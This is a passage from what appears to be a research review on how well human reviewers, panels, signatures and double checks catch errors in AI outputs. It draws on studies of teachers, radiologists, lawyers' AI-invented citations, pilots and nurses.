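Unlike most of these studies, *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) reports both of the rates needed to judge a reviewer. Dong and colleagues asked 12 experts with teaching experience to score 12 teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. The experts then saw an AI system's scores and reasons, and recorded how far they agreed with each. Dong and colleagues had replaced some of the AI's scores with planted errors at least two points off. They told the experts that the AI could be wrong, but not that anyone had tampered with its scores.

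The experts caught 44% of 26 planted errors and flagged 10% of the AI's correct scores. The hypothetical reviewers in the first worked example above had the same two rates. The experts caught 55% of the errors that were four points off, but only 29% of those that were two points off.

These rates depend on the cutoff. Dong and colleagues counted an error as caught if an expert rated her agreement at 2 or below out of 5. Counting a 3 as well would raise both the catch rate and the false-alarm rate. They therefore also calculated how often an expert agreed less with a randomly chosen planted error than with a randomly chosen correct score. The result was 77%, compared with 50% for guessing. The experts clearly had some ability to tell good scores from bad ones, but they were far from reliable, even though Dong and colleagues had kept only planted errors that somebody could verify from the video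 itself.

After seeing the AI's scores, the experts rarely changed their own. They revised 21% of their ratings where the AI's score was a planted error and 17% where it was correct. They had already scored every video without the AI, so an expert who saw an absurd score, disagreed with it and kept her original rating had done what a reviewer should do. The result matters more for organisations in which the AI's answer stands unless someone changes it, because an expert there who doubts the score but leaves it alone has approved it.

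The study also gives an example of an error that reviewers would not have caught by looking harder. One video placed the copying of DNA at the wrong stage of cell division. All 12 experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct when they scored it without help, and one commented that they didn't know enough biology to judge. The AI system found the mistake. Unlike Skitka's students, these reviewers were paying attention, but they still could not have safely signed off the video.

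The experts in that study recorded their own view before seeing the AI's. In *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) instead showed teachers a piece of student work that already had a score, which was deliberately too harsh or too lenient. They told some teachers that a person had given the score and others that an AI system had. The work and the score were otherwise identical, so any difference in how teachers corrected the score had to come from the label.

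When the score was too harsh, the teachers' revised marks were 22% further from the correct one if they thought the score came from AI rather than a colleague. If they left a student 10 points short when correcting a colleague, they would leave her about 12 points short when correcting AI. When the score was too lenient, believing it came from AI made no measurable difference. Goulas and colleagues attribute more than half of the effect to teachers seeing the harsh AI as more able and more responsible for the result.

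Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* describes a study of more than 1,300 Greek teachers. Those least likely to challenge a harsh AI score were younger, had postgraduate degrees, or described themselves as confident with technology. A school might well choose such a teacher to check its marking software.

Labelling advice as coming from AI doesn't always change its effect. In an earlier experiment by Gaube and colleagues, which Roy and colleagues describe, clinicians received advice that was sometimes wrong and was labelled as coming from either AI or a human expert. Wrong advice reduced their accuracy by about the same amount under either label. Some apparent deference to machines may therefore be deference to any answer people are shown. If so, a reviewer who signs off a colleague's draft is prone to some of the same deference.

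The work it takes to object also affects how often reviewers do it. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 Americans checked figures on greenhouse gas emissions that an AI system had supposedly extracted from company reports. Each participant saw ten tables and could accept the AI's figure or flag it as wrong. Some also had to type in the correct value when they flagged an error. They flagged fewer figures and accepted more wrong ones than the other participants did, even though the correct value was in the table.

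Similarly, refusing to sign off often takes more effort than approving. The emergency doctor can approve a finding with a click, but if she rejects it, she will probably have to explain why, call a radiologist and keep the patient waiting. An organisation that wants honest refusals should make them about as easy as approvals.

Beck and colleagues made the AI's first three answers either all correct or all wrong, expecting people to judge it by those answers. The *Harvard Data Science Review* version of *Bias in the Loop* reports that this made no meaningful difference. A bonus payment for accuracy didn't help either. The best predictor of performance was the participant's attitude to AI, measured a week earlier in what looked like an unrelated survey. People who were sceptical of AI caught more of its errors and were more accurate overall, so they weren't simply rejecting everything.

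### Evidence that reviewers can do better

Critics of this research often object that the participants had little reason to care. Crowd workers paid by the task earn the most by finishing quickly, and nobody is harmed if a student misses an event in a simulated flight. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, looked for this pattern in earlier experiments and list nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The four that did not all used experts doing tasks from their own work. Most of the nine used crowd workers, or experts doing something unrelated to their jobs. When experts did show automation bias on their own kind of task, the effect was much weaker.

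The pattern is suggestive, but the numbers are small and inconsistent, since the descriptions of the nine studies cover ten. Many of the studies with stronger bias also asked people to predict the future, for example whether a defendant would reoffend, which is harder than checking a present fact. A realistic task is evidently not enough by itself to prevent bias, since Dratsch's radiologists were reading mammograms and their accuracy still fell sharply when the suggestion was wrong. But they knew that no patient was waiting for the result, and no experiment with invented errors can fully remove that difference from real practice.

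*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) found that 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, did better on an exercise than the 702 young people with some university education who had done it in nine countries. Participants had a few seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received advice from an AI system or a human analyst, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer.

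In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of cases, and the public in 9.0%. Those percentages include rounds in which the advice was correct. In rounds with wrong advice, the rates were about 8% and 18% after adjusting for differences such as age and sex. Even the public resisted most of the wrong advice, probably partly because, unlike Dratsch's radiologists, they had committed to an answer before seeing the advice.

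Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets' education, which includes work with AI, helped them judge when to trust it. There are other explanations. The cadets were also much better at the task, identifying 77% of aircraft correctly in practice rounds, compared with 52% for the public, which is barely better than chance. People who can identify the aircraft themselves have less need of advice. Adjusting for practice scores didn't remove the difference between the groups, but five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill. The cadets also took the test three years after the public, when AI was more familiar.

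The cadets found AI more exciting than the public did and saw more uses for it, but on balance they rejected the idea, which the public accepted, that AI is more accurate than people. In the other experiments, Beck's best reviewers were sceptics, and the Greek teachers who deferred most were comfortable with technology. These results suggest that managers should look for reviewers who know something about how AI fails, and shouldn't assume that enthusiasm for using it is a substitute.

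The cadets rejected correct AI advice about as often as the public did, in 44.4% of rounds compared with 45.1% by Kahn and colleagues' measure. But the measure counts everyone who kept their first answer when the advice was correct, so it can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own judgement.

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) asked professional radiologists to assess chest X-rays with and without an AI system's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The history improved their assessments. On average, the AI's predictions didn't, even though they contained useful information. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight compared with their own impressions. They also treated the predictions as an independent second opinion, although the predictions were based on the same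 X-rays.

This finding is compatible with Dratsch's, even though the radiologists in that study seemed to trust the AI too much. If an AI system is more accurate than the person checking it, the best available policy is to follow it most of the time, including sometimes when it is wrong. A reviewer who follows it less than that will catch a few more errors but reject many more correct outputs. A low catch rate therefore doesn't prove that a reviewer is too trusting. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless radiologists could learn to use the predictions better, it would usually be best to give each case to either the radiologist or the AI, rather than both.

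| Study | Reviewers and task | Share of AI outputs that were wrong | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skitka | Students monitoring a simulated flight | 12 of 100 events | Caught 59% of unannounced events with the aid and 97% without it |
| Dratsch and colleagues | Radiologists rating mammograms | 12 of 40 | Rated 20% to 46% correctly when the suggestion was wrong, depending on experience |
| Dong and colleagues | Experts checking scores for teaching videos | 26 planted errors, compared with 80 correct scores | Caught 44%, with 10% false alarms |
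| Goulas and colleagues | Teachers correcting a student's mark | All | Left a 22% larger gap after a harsh score if it was labelled AI |
| Beck and colleagues | Members of the public checking extracted figures | Varied; none or all of the first three | Accepted more errors if rejecting one meant typing the right figure |
| Kahn and colleagues | Cadets and young members of the public identifying aircraft | About half | Followed about 8% (cadets) and 18% (public) of wrong advice |

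The third column is a reason for caution about all of these results. Few hospitals would buy software that misread 30% of mammograms, and reviewers who see so many errors are often reminded to stay alert. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more errors of this kind with automation that was consistently very accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. A reviewer who sees one error in 500 outputs may well do worse than the people in these experiments, especially when a heavy workload reduces her attention.

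### Whether having to sign makes people check

None of the experiments so far isolates the effect of a signature. In principle, a signature could help a good deal, because many of the errors in them were visible to anyone who looked. In its press release on the mammography experiment, the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) quoted Dratsch's advice that making users feel accountable for their decisions can help reduce automation bias, although his experiment hadn't tested this.

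Writers who make this claim tend to rely on a few 1990s experiments by a group that included Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and Mark Burdick. In a thesis on accountability and automation, Wilkins cites their last experiment as evidence that accountability improves performance. Bodkin and colleagues cite the group's earlier work in their proposal for audits at AI companies. The original results are more mixed than these references suggest.

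In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested professional pilots in a flight simulator with a computerised cockpit. The automation sometimes failed to report a problem or gave a false indication, and the researchers varied whether they made the pilots accountable for their performance. Making them accountable had no significant effect. When the researchers went back through the results, they found that some pilots had felt accountable anyway, and that these pilots were more likely to check the automation against other instruments.

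Later writers tend to remember this finding, but it is a correlation. Conscientious pilots probably both feel responsible and check their instruments, and the result doesn't suggest that a careless pilot would become conscientious if an airline asked her to sign a form. The experiment included something close to that, and it didn't work.

Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996) are similarly careful in their wording. Their title, *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, implies that accountability helps, but the abstract describes people who "perceived themselves as accountable". Whether an organisation can produce that perception by assigning responsibility is a separate question.

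*Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, is the best evidence that it can. They used students and a simulated flight task, as in Skitka's NASA experiment, and told some students that they would be accountable for their performance. Students who were accountable for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, made fewer errors of both omission and commission. Because the researchers decided who was accountable, this result is evidence of cause and effect, unlike the pattern among the pilots.

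A plausible explanation for the difference between the two experiments is that pilots already have plenty of reasons to be careful. They can lose their licences or their lives, so a researcher's reminder adds little. Students in a laboratory have almost no reason to care whether they miss a gauge, so a little accountability makes a large difference. If that's right, a required signature will have the most effect on people who would otherwise feel no responsibility for the output, and the least on doctors, lawyers and other professionals who already answer for their work. Those professionals are the people whose signatures organisations most often rely on. The experiments don't test this explanation directly, and pilots and students differ in many other ways.

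What the person is accountable for also matters. The students knew that somebody would judge their accuracy or overall performance. A doctor who signs a form saying she has reviewed the software's finding may expect trouble only if the signature is missing, or if a patient is harmed and somebody traces the error back to her. That gives her a stronger reason to sign than to check the finding. If the hospital planted errors among the findings and discussed the results with her, her situation would be much closer to that of the students in Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's study.

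Other attempts to motivate reviewers have had disappointing results. Beck and colleagues' bonus for accuracy made no difference. In another NASA experiment, Skitka found that ordering students to verify every instruction didn't significantly reduce their errors. Like a signature, an order to verify makes clear who must check but doesn't make checking easier.

### Signed court filings with invented citations

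Courts offer a test of accountability outside the laboratory. When a lawyer signs a filing in an American federal court, she certifies that she has made a reasonable inquiry and that her legal arguments have a basis in the law. A judge can fine her if she hasn't. Citations are also unusually easy to check. Each names a case, a court and a date, so a lawyer with a legal database can find out in a minute or two whether the case exists.

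Lawyers have nevertheless signed many filings that cite cases invented by AI. The first to become widely known was in *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's injury claim against an airline. A New York lawyer, Steven Schwartz, used ChatGPT for research and drafted a filing citing several nonexistent cases. He wasn't admitted to practise in the federal court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed it. LoDuca had read the draft for style and obvious mistakes but hadn't looked up any of the cases, because he trusted Schwartz. In June 2023 the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

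LoDuca did review the document he approved, but he checked how well it read rather than whether its cases existed. It read well because ChatGPT writes fluently, and rereading it would not have shown him that the cases were invented. He needed to look them up in a database, and nothing about signing prompted him to do so.

By 2026 American lawyers widely knew that AI could produce false citations, and many firms had rules to prevent such errors from reaching court. Sullivan & Cromwell, one of the country's leading law firms, required its lawyers to verify anything AI produced. In April 2026 it apologised to a federal bankruptcy judge in New York for false citations and other AI-generated errors in a motion it had filed in the Prince Global Holdings case. The firm said that its lawyers had not followed its policies when preparing the motion, and that a second review had missed the errors.

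The approval failed at the same point as LoDuca's. Everyone involved was able to look up a case, and the firm had told them to do it. But the people who approved the motion could do so without knowing whether anyone had opened the sources, and a finished motion looks the same either way. If the firm had required a copy of each cited case with the draft, somebody would have discovered the invented ones while trying to find them.

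The signature may prevent many more errors than it lets through, so we can't calculate a catch rate from cases like these. But they show that a personal signature, backed by fines and public embarrassment, doesn't guarantee even a two-minute check. In the Sullivan & Cromwell case, the opposing law firm found the errors.

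## Whether a second reviewer or a panel catches what the first missed

Sullivan & Cromwell's false citations got past two reviews. Organisations still tend to respond to a missed error by adding another reviewer, and the AI Act similarly requires two people to confirm a biometric match. An extra reviewer helps only by catching errors that the first would miss, so she helps less the more their mistakes overlap.

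### What independence is worth

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, worked out when a group's vote is better than one person's judgement. His jury theorem concerns a group that decides by majority between two answers, one of which is right. Each member must have the same chance $p$ of being right, with $p$ more than one half. The votes must also be independent, meaning that once we know the right answer, learning how one member voted doesn't help us predict how the others voted. Under these conditions, a majority is right more often than any single member, and a large enough group is almost always right.

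The formula given earlier for three reviewers' flags, $3p^2-2p^3$, is also the probability that a majority of three is right. If each member is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78.4% of the time. With the same individual accuracy, a majority of five would be right 83.7% of the time, and a majority of eleven about 92%.

When $p$ is below one half, voting lowers accuracy. Three people who are each right 40% of the time produce a majority that is right 35% of the time. This can happen in reviewing because reviewers may be good at recognising correct outputs but bad at recognising wrong ones. The reviewers in the running example are right about 90% of correct outputs but only 44% of wrong ones. If three of them vote independently, their overall accuracy rises from 88% to 94%, but they catch 21 of the 50 errors, compared with 22 for a single reviewer. A hospital could therefore truthfully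 report that its panel was more accurate than its individual doctors even though the panel missed more bleeds.

Independence is usually the harder condition to meet. To see what happens without it, suppose that two reviewers each miss a share $q$ of wrong outputs, and score each miss as 1 and each catch as 0. The variance of either reviewer's score is $q(1-q)$. The covariance of the two scores is the probability that both reviewers miss, minus $q^2$, which is what that probability would be if they were independent. The correlation $\rho$ is the covariance divided by the variance, and rearranging gives

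$$P(\text{both miss})=q^2+\rho q(1-q)$$

Reviewers who each catch 44% of errors have a miss rate $q$ of 0.56. If their misses are independent, both miss 31% of the errors, and together they catch 69%. If the correlation $\rho$ between their misses is 0.5, both miss 44% and together they catch 56%. At a correlation of 1, they always miss the same errors, and the second reviewer adds nothing. In general, the second reviewer adds $(1-\rho)q(1-q)$ to the catch rate, so a correlation of 0.5 adds half as much as independent misses would.

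Reviewers' misses can correlate even if the reviewers never speak to each other. The discussion of scalable oversight used a hypothetical set of 50 errors, half of which reviewers recognise 88% of the time and half of which they never recognise. If two reviewers checked for those errors separately, their misses would have a correlation of about 0.79, and they would catch 49% of the errors between them. They miss the same errors because those errors are hard for both, and keeping the reviewers apart would not change that.

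The organisation must also decide what to do when the reviewers disagree. It can let one objection block an output, or require both reviewers to object. The table applies these rules to the 1,000 outputs in the running example. The last two columns assume a correlation of 0.5 between the two reviewers' misses, and the same correlation between their false alarms.

| Rule | Errors caught (of 50), if independent | False alarms (of 950), if independent | Errors caught, if correlated | False alarms, if correlated |
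|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer alone | 22 | 95 | 22 | 95 |
| One objection blocks | 34 | 181 | 28 | 138 |
| Both must object | 10 | 10 | 16 | 52 |

When one objection is enough, the pair catches more errors than a single reviewer but raises many more false alarms. Some of the extra catches come merely from flagging more outputs. A lone reviewer who added flags at random until she had raised 181 false alarms, as many as the independent pair, would catch about 25 errors. The pair catches 34, which is a clear improvement. Correlated reviewers catch 28, compared with 23 for a lone reviewer matched in the same way. Part of that smaller gain might disappear if the lone reviewer chose her extra flags sensibly instead of at random.

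A common compromise is to call in a third reviewer only when the first two disagree. This gives the same result as a majority vote of three, but if the reviewers make errors independently, the third would see only about one output in five.

### Two people at the same screen

Skitka's group at the University of Illinois tested directly whether a partner reduces automation bias. In this experiment for NASA, which Skitka reported alongside the flight simulation above, 144 students worked as 48 pairs and 48 individuals. As before, the automated aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions, while the gauges and map were always right. In each pair, the pilot followed the target and pressed all the buttons. The co-pilot helped watch the display while working through 75 multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties. The experimenters told both students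 that they were responsible for monitoring.

The experimenters also varied the training. They told some students that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges and map, and others that they must. The rest also had to verify every instruction, and were taught about errors of omission and commission and how to avoid them. Half of the students also saw the word "Verify" beside each instruction.

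On average, participants missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Neither having a partner nor seeing the prompt significantly changed either number. Training about the two kinds of error reduced only errors of commission. Students who received it followed 2.59 wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after the ordinary training and 3.31 among those taught only that they must verify.

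This is probably because an instruction lets a trained student know when to be suspicious and which gauge to check. If the aid gives no instruction, she has no prompt to check and must keep watching everything.

The lack of benefit from a partner is surprising. An average of 1.85 misses is about 31% of the six events. If a lone student misses 31% of events, two students watching independently should together miss just under 10%, or about 0.6 events. With 48 crews in each group, the experiment would probably have detected an improvement that large, though it could have overlooked a small one.

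The co-pilots had sums to do, which may have distracted them, and a co-pilot who noticed a problem had to persuade the pilot to act. But both conditions are common in shared work. A second doctor in an emergency department has her own patients and usually advises the colleague who makes the decision. The two students also watched the same display and received the same announcements from the aid, so whatever made one relax was likely to affect the other. Crews of professional pilots also showed automation bias in a parallel NASA simulation, but it included no pilots working alone for comparison.

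### Two radiologists reading separately

In Norway's breast screening, two radiologists score every mammogram from 1 (normal) to 5 (highly suspicious) without knowing each other's score. If either gives a 2 or higher, the case goes to a consensus meeting to decide whether to recall the woman for further tests. If the two radiologists can't agree, they consult a third.

In *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations*, Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues (2022) analysed the records of 487,118 women whose mammograms were read by two radiologists. Screening found 3,024 cancers, and in 697 of these (23%) one radiologist had flagged the mammogram while the other had scored it as normal. Those cancers tended to be smaller, with a median diameter of 11 mm for invasive tumours, compared with 14 mm for the ones that both radiologists had flagged.

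The second reader in Norway raised detection by about 13%, not 23%. A single reader would have noticed about half of the 697 cancers that only one of the two readers noticed, so adding the second reader found roughly 350 more. It also led to some 4,000 recalls of women who turned out not to have cancer, or about 12 for each extra cancer found. (This assumes that the consensus meeting would have treated a single reader's suspicions in the same way.) Screening programmes generally consider this worthwhile, because a further test does much less harm than a missed cancer, but an organisation checking routine AI-written letters might not.

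The Norwegian readers' misses were probably correlated as well. If every cancer had been equally easy to see and the readers' misses had been independent, the figures above would imply that each reader found about 87% of cancers and that both missed about 50 cancers. But doctors diagnosed cancer before the next screening in 735 women whom both readers had cleared. Many of those tumours were invisible or did not yet exist at the time of the mammogram. Martiniussen and colleagues cite earlier research in which radiologists who knew about the later diagnosis could see 20–25% of such cancers on the original images. That would be about 150 to 180 of the 735, three times as many as independence predicts. Hindsight makes faint signs easier to see, so the number of avoidable misses may be lower, but it would have to be much lower to be consistent with independent misses.

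These radiologists read X-rays without AI. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, tested the same kind of double reading when both readers could see an AI system's assessment. Three radiologists reread old mammograms from 758 women in Stockholm, half of whom had been diagnosed with cancer within two years. Two radiologists assessed each case separately, and two of the three discussed it if either had flagged it. They did this first without AI, then again six weeks later with an AI score and marks on suspicious areas.

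| Who read the mammograms | Cancers detected | Healthy women recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Original screening radiologists | 61% | 2% |
| Study radiologists without AI | 81% | 33% |
| Study radiologists with AI | 75% | 14% |

The first two rows differ mainly because of the number of cancers. Nobody told the study radiologists that half of the women had cancer, but they probably noticed far more of it than usual and began to flag anything doubtful. They also lacked the earlier images and medical histories that the original readers had. The same thing could happen in tests with planted errors. If a tester plants too many, reviewers will become more suspicious than usual, and the test will exaggerate their catch rate.

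The AI instead led both readers to flag fewer women. Researchers in an earlier study had set its threshold to flag about the same share of healthy women as the average radiologist does in ordinary screening, so it flagged women much less readily than the study radiologists had come to. Compared with their readings six weeks earlier, the readers withdrew 168 flags and added only six. Most of the withdrawals were correct, but 57 involved women who had cancer. After the discussions, the radiologists with AI missed 39 cancers that they had found without it and found 16 that they had missed without it, a net loss of 23.

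Overall, this may still have been an improvement. If the readers had withdrawn flags at random until they recalled only 14% of healthy women, they would have detected about 35% of the cancers, far fewer than the 75% they found with AI. But because the session with AI always came second, some of the change could have come from practice or from more caution about false alarms. A hospital that relies on double reading to catch the AI's mistakes still faces the risk that a single mistaken score can mislead both readers.

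### Committees whose members never met

*Tool and tutor?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports cancer-diagnosis experiments in which AI made people's errors less alike. At a teaching hospital in China, 336 trainees with little radiology experience classified 30 lung scans as benign or malignant. The researchers randomly assigned trainees to have an AI system's help in a preparatory workshop, during the diagnosis, in both or in neither. The system classified 25 of the 30 scans correctly.

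He and his colleagues then used a computer to form every possible committee of three from the trainees in each group, and worked out how each would have voted. They compared the results with the accuracy that Condorcet's formula predicts for three independent members.

| When trainees had AI help | Average trainee | Committee of three | Committee if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 67.8% | 70.5% | 75.6% |
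| In the workshop only | 71.0% | 73.3% | 79.7% |
| During the diagnosis only | 75.5% | 82.6% | 84.9% |
| Both times | 81.3% | 88.8% | 90.8% |

Without AI, voting improved the trainees' accuracy by less than three percentage points, about a third of the gain expected if their errors had been independent. They had worked alone, so conformity and laziness can't explain the shortfall. But they had attended the same lecture and seen the same practice cases, and presumably found the same scans difficult.

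AI help in the workshop made individual trainees better but left the committees slightly further below the independent result, perhaps because the trainees had all learned the same way of reading a scan. AI help during the diagnosis brought the committees closer to that result, and voting then achieved about three-quarters of the possible gain. The trainees rejected two-thirds of the AI's wrong classifications, which reduced the risk that three people consulting the same system would repeat the same mistakes. The AI seems to have corrected many of their shared errors, leaving errors that varied more from person to person.

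A second experiment, with 240 other trainees, suggests that the benefit can last. Trainees who had AI help with the first 15 scans and none with the next 15 formed committees that judged 93.2% of the later scans correctly, compared with 82.1% for committees of trainees who had never had help. Neither group reached full independence, but the first group's shortfall was half as large.

The result from He and colleagues contradicts Al-Bazzaz's less than it seems to. In both experiments, readers with AI available during the diagnosis raised fewer false alarms and missed more cancers than readers without it, unless they had also trained with it. Whether a shared AI makes a panel's errors more alike depends on which errors it removes and which it introduces. It can make a panel more diverse if it is right where people commonly go wrong, but an error that people find convincing will give the whole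 panel the same false belief. An organisation can't tell from the average results above which kind of system it has.

### Giving the AI a vote

Another option is to hide the AI's opinion from the reviewers. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, studied a procedure in which a person and an AI system each judge a case without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, their answer stands; otherwise a second person, who hasn't seen the AI's answer either, breaks the tie. The result is the same as a majority vote among two people and the AI.

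Berger and colleagues simulated this procedure with data from ten earlier experiments, covering more than 41,000 decisions on subjects including skin cancer, faked videos, news headlines and whether offenders would be arrested again. They compared it with the usual arrangement, in which one person sees the AI's advice and makes the final decision. Separate judgements were more accurate in all ten datasets, by an average of 4.45 percentage points. The first person and the AI disagreed, and so needed a tiebreaker, in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset.

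This is good evidence for keeping judgements separate if the aim is to get as many answers right as possible, but much weaker evidence that doing so catches the AI's mistakes. Compared with advice, separate judgements were about 10 points more accurate when the AI was right and about 12 points less accurate when it was wrong, so both the false-alarm rate and the catch rate fell. Separate judgements were more accurate overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases. On these averages, they would lose that advantage if the AI were right in only about 53%.

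Berger and colleagues traced the difference to how each arrangement settles disagreements. People who had already given an answer tended to keep it when the AI contradicted them. They switched to the AI's answer in only 34% of the cases where it was right and they were wrong, but kept their own in 80% of the cases where they were right and it was wrong. Tiebreakers, who had no earlier answer to defend, sided with the AI in 71% of disagreements where it was right but rejected it in only 47% of those where it was wrong.

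When the AI was wrong and the first person was right, the tiebreaker sided with the AI slightly more than half the time. This is no better than tossing a coin, because the cases that mislead an AI are often hard for people too. The procedure also misses any mistake that the AI and the first person share, since a case goes to a tiebreaker only when they disagree.

The choice of tiebreaker makes a large difference. In five datasets that allowed the comparison, Berger and colleagues sorted people by how accurate they were without AI. Among the least accurate third, the separate procedure beat AI advice by 17 points when the tiebreaker came from the most accurate third, but did slightly worse than advice when the tiebreaker also came from the least accurate third. The separate procedure also did worse than some forms of AI advice with explanations when people had to identify fake hotel reviews,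 a task at which unaided people were right only 51% of the time. People that inaccurate barely meet Condorcet's requirement that voters be better than chance, so the second vote adds almost nothing. An organisation with only one expert should probably use that person as the tiebreaker.

Berger's results suggest a different rule for a board that wants to catch rare but serious AI errors. If a person working separately disagrees with the AI, the board could hold the output for investigation, even if a second person votes to release it. That would preserve every correct objection by the first reviewer but cause more false alarms.

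### What happens when reviewers confer

In most organisations, reviewers talk to each other. Discussion can reveal a fact that only one reviewer knew, which voting can't do, but it can also make reviewers less careful and their opinions less independent.

One cause is social loafing, the tendency to make less effort in a group than alone. In a 1989 experiment by Stephen Harkins and Kate Szymanski, one of those Skitka summarises, people in groups of three thought of only 75% as many uses for a common object as they did alone. On a task that involved noticing brief flashes on a screen, groups made more than twice as many errors. The flash task is closer to checking AI outputs, since both require people to keep looking for something that rarely appears.

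Reviewers who relax because someone else is also checking can cancel out the benefit of a second review. Two careful reviewers who each catch 44% of errors catch 69% between them if their misses are independent. If each relaxes and catches only 33%, the pair catches 55%. At 25% each, they catch 44%, so the organisation pays for two reviewers but catches no more errors than one careful reviewer would alone.

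The presence of others doesn't always have this effect, and Skitka also cites research in which people worked faster or produced more ideas in company. The psychologist Robert Zajonc explained the mixed results by suggesting that an audience strengthens whatever a person is already inclined to do, which usually helps with familiar tasks and often hurts with difficult ones. If he is right, a watching colleague might make a reviewer check more or approve more readily, depending on the reviewer's habit.

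Discussion also favours information that everybody already has. Suppose each member of a three-person board has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact she knows. A fact that all three know will come up with probability $1-0.7^3$, or about 66%, while a fact that only one of them knows will come up 30% of the time. The psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus demonstrated the problem in 1985 with groups choosing a candidate for student president. When they divided the information so that no member could tell alone which candidate was best, the groups usually failed to combine what they knew and chose somebody else.

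A review board can overlook something important that only one member knows, because its members typically receive the same file. If one of them knows that the patient fell last week but the file doesn't mention it, the board is still likely to spend most of its time on the test results everyone has seen. Once a senior member has given her opinion, the others may also hesitate to raise a fact that seems to contradict it.

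One remedy is to have reviewers record their judgements before they confer, as the Norwegian radiologists do. In consensus meetings, they considered about 50,000 women whom at least one reader had flagged, and dismissed 60% of them. Doctors diagnosed cancer in 117 of the dismissed women before their next screening, and the next screening found cancer in another 277. Even if all of those tumours had been visible at the time of the meeting, and some can't have been, the radiologists would have dismissed only about 11% of the flagged women with cancer. Their discussions clearly separated false alarms from real ones, though imperfectly. The women they dismissed were still more than twice as likely to develop cancer before the next screening as women neither reader had flagged.

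The discussions in Al-Bazzaz's study were much less useful. In the session without AI, the radiologists dismissed 13 of the 444 women whom at least one reader had flagged, and 11 of those 13 had cancer. Since 72% of the flagged women had cancer, dismissing 13 at random would have missed about nine cancers. In the session with AI, they dismissed 15 women, 11 of whom had cancer. These numbers are too small to show that discussion did harm, but nothing in them suggests that it helped. The Norwegian meetings had many more false alarms to remove, and their members could compare new images with earlier ones.

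### Double-checking medicines

Hospitals have long used two people to prevent errors in giving medicines. One nurse prepares a dose, and a second nurse checks the drug, the amount and the patient's identity before the patient receives it. Safety guidance often calls for an independent check, in which the second nurse works these out for herself. In a primed check, the first nurse tells her what the answer should be, for example by reading out the dose and asking her to confirm it.

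The trials show some benefit from a second nurse, but mostly for errors that are easy to recognise. PSNet's *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (2018) describes a simulation by Douglass and colleagues in which double-checking increased the number of planted errors that nurses detected. NursingCenter's *A Literature Review of Independent Double Checks* (2019) breaks this down by type of error. Nurses who double-checked were better at noticing that they had the wrong vial, but a dose that was wrong for the patient's weight was harder to spot. Fourteen of 21 pairs missed it when they double-checked, compared with 20 of 22 when only one nurse checked, a difference that could be due to chance.

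Evidence from real wards is less encouraging. The survey *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes* describes an older comparison in which double-checking reduced errors from 2.98 to 2.12 per 1,000 medicines given, though the researchers who made the comparison doubted that this reduction was clinically important. Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2019) reviewed 13 studies in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* and judged only three to be of good quality. One of the three found that double-checking was associated with significantly fewer errors, one found no association, and one measured only whether nurses followed the procedure. None of the 13 studies measured harm to patients.

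In *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them*, the Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), an American organisation that promotes double checks for selected medicines, argues that hospitals should keep using the procedure judiciously. It has a point, because weak studies are poor evidence that a procedure fails. Only three of the 13 studies in the review reported whether and how they distinguished independent checks from primed ones, so the review offers little evidence about the version that ISMP recommends.

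Independent checks may also be rare in practice. In 2016, researchers watched nurses give 5,140 doses at a children's hospital in Sydney. The hospital required independent double checks for 3,563 of these doses, and its policy barred nurses from revealing the details to each other beforehand. The nurses checked independently for only 36 doses, or 1%. For another 92.5%, they did a "primed" check, in which one nurse had already given the other some of the details. Errors were about as common when nurses double-checked, at 72 per 100 doses, as when they didn't, at 71. We can learn almost nothing from these figures about how well independent checks work, but they show how easily a required independent check can become a colleague's confirmation. The same could happen under the AI Act's rule that two people must "separately" verify a biometric match, if the second person can see the first person's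 answer before checking.

*Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a systematic review, points out that a record of a completed double check doesn't establish that the second nurse worked independently or was paying attention. Interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of an available colleague make proper checks less likely.

A second nurse can also check the step that contains an error and still miss it. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* describes 29 errors that nurses could still have stopped at the double check. All 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 cases, the nurses checked the step that was wrong and neither recognised the mistake. Resuscitation is unusually stressful, so this is probably close to the worst case.

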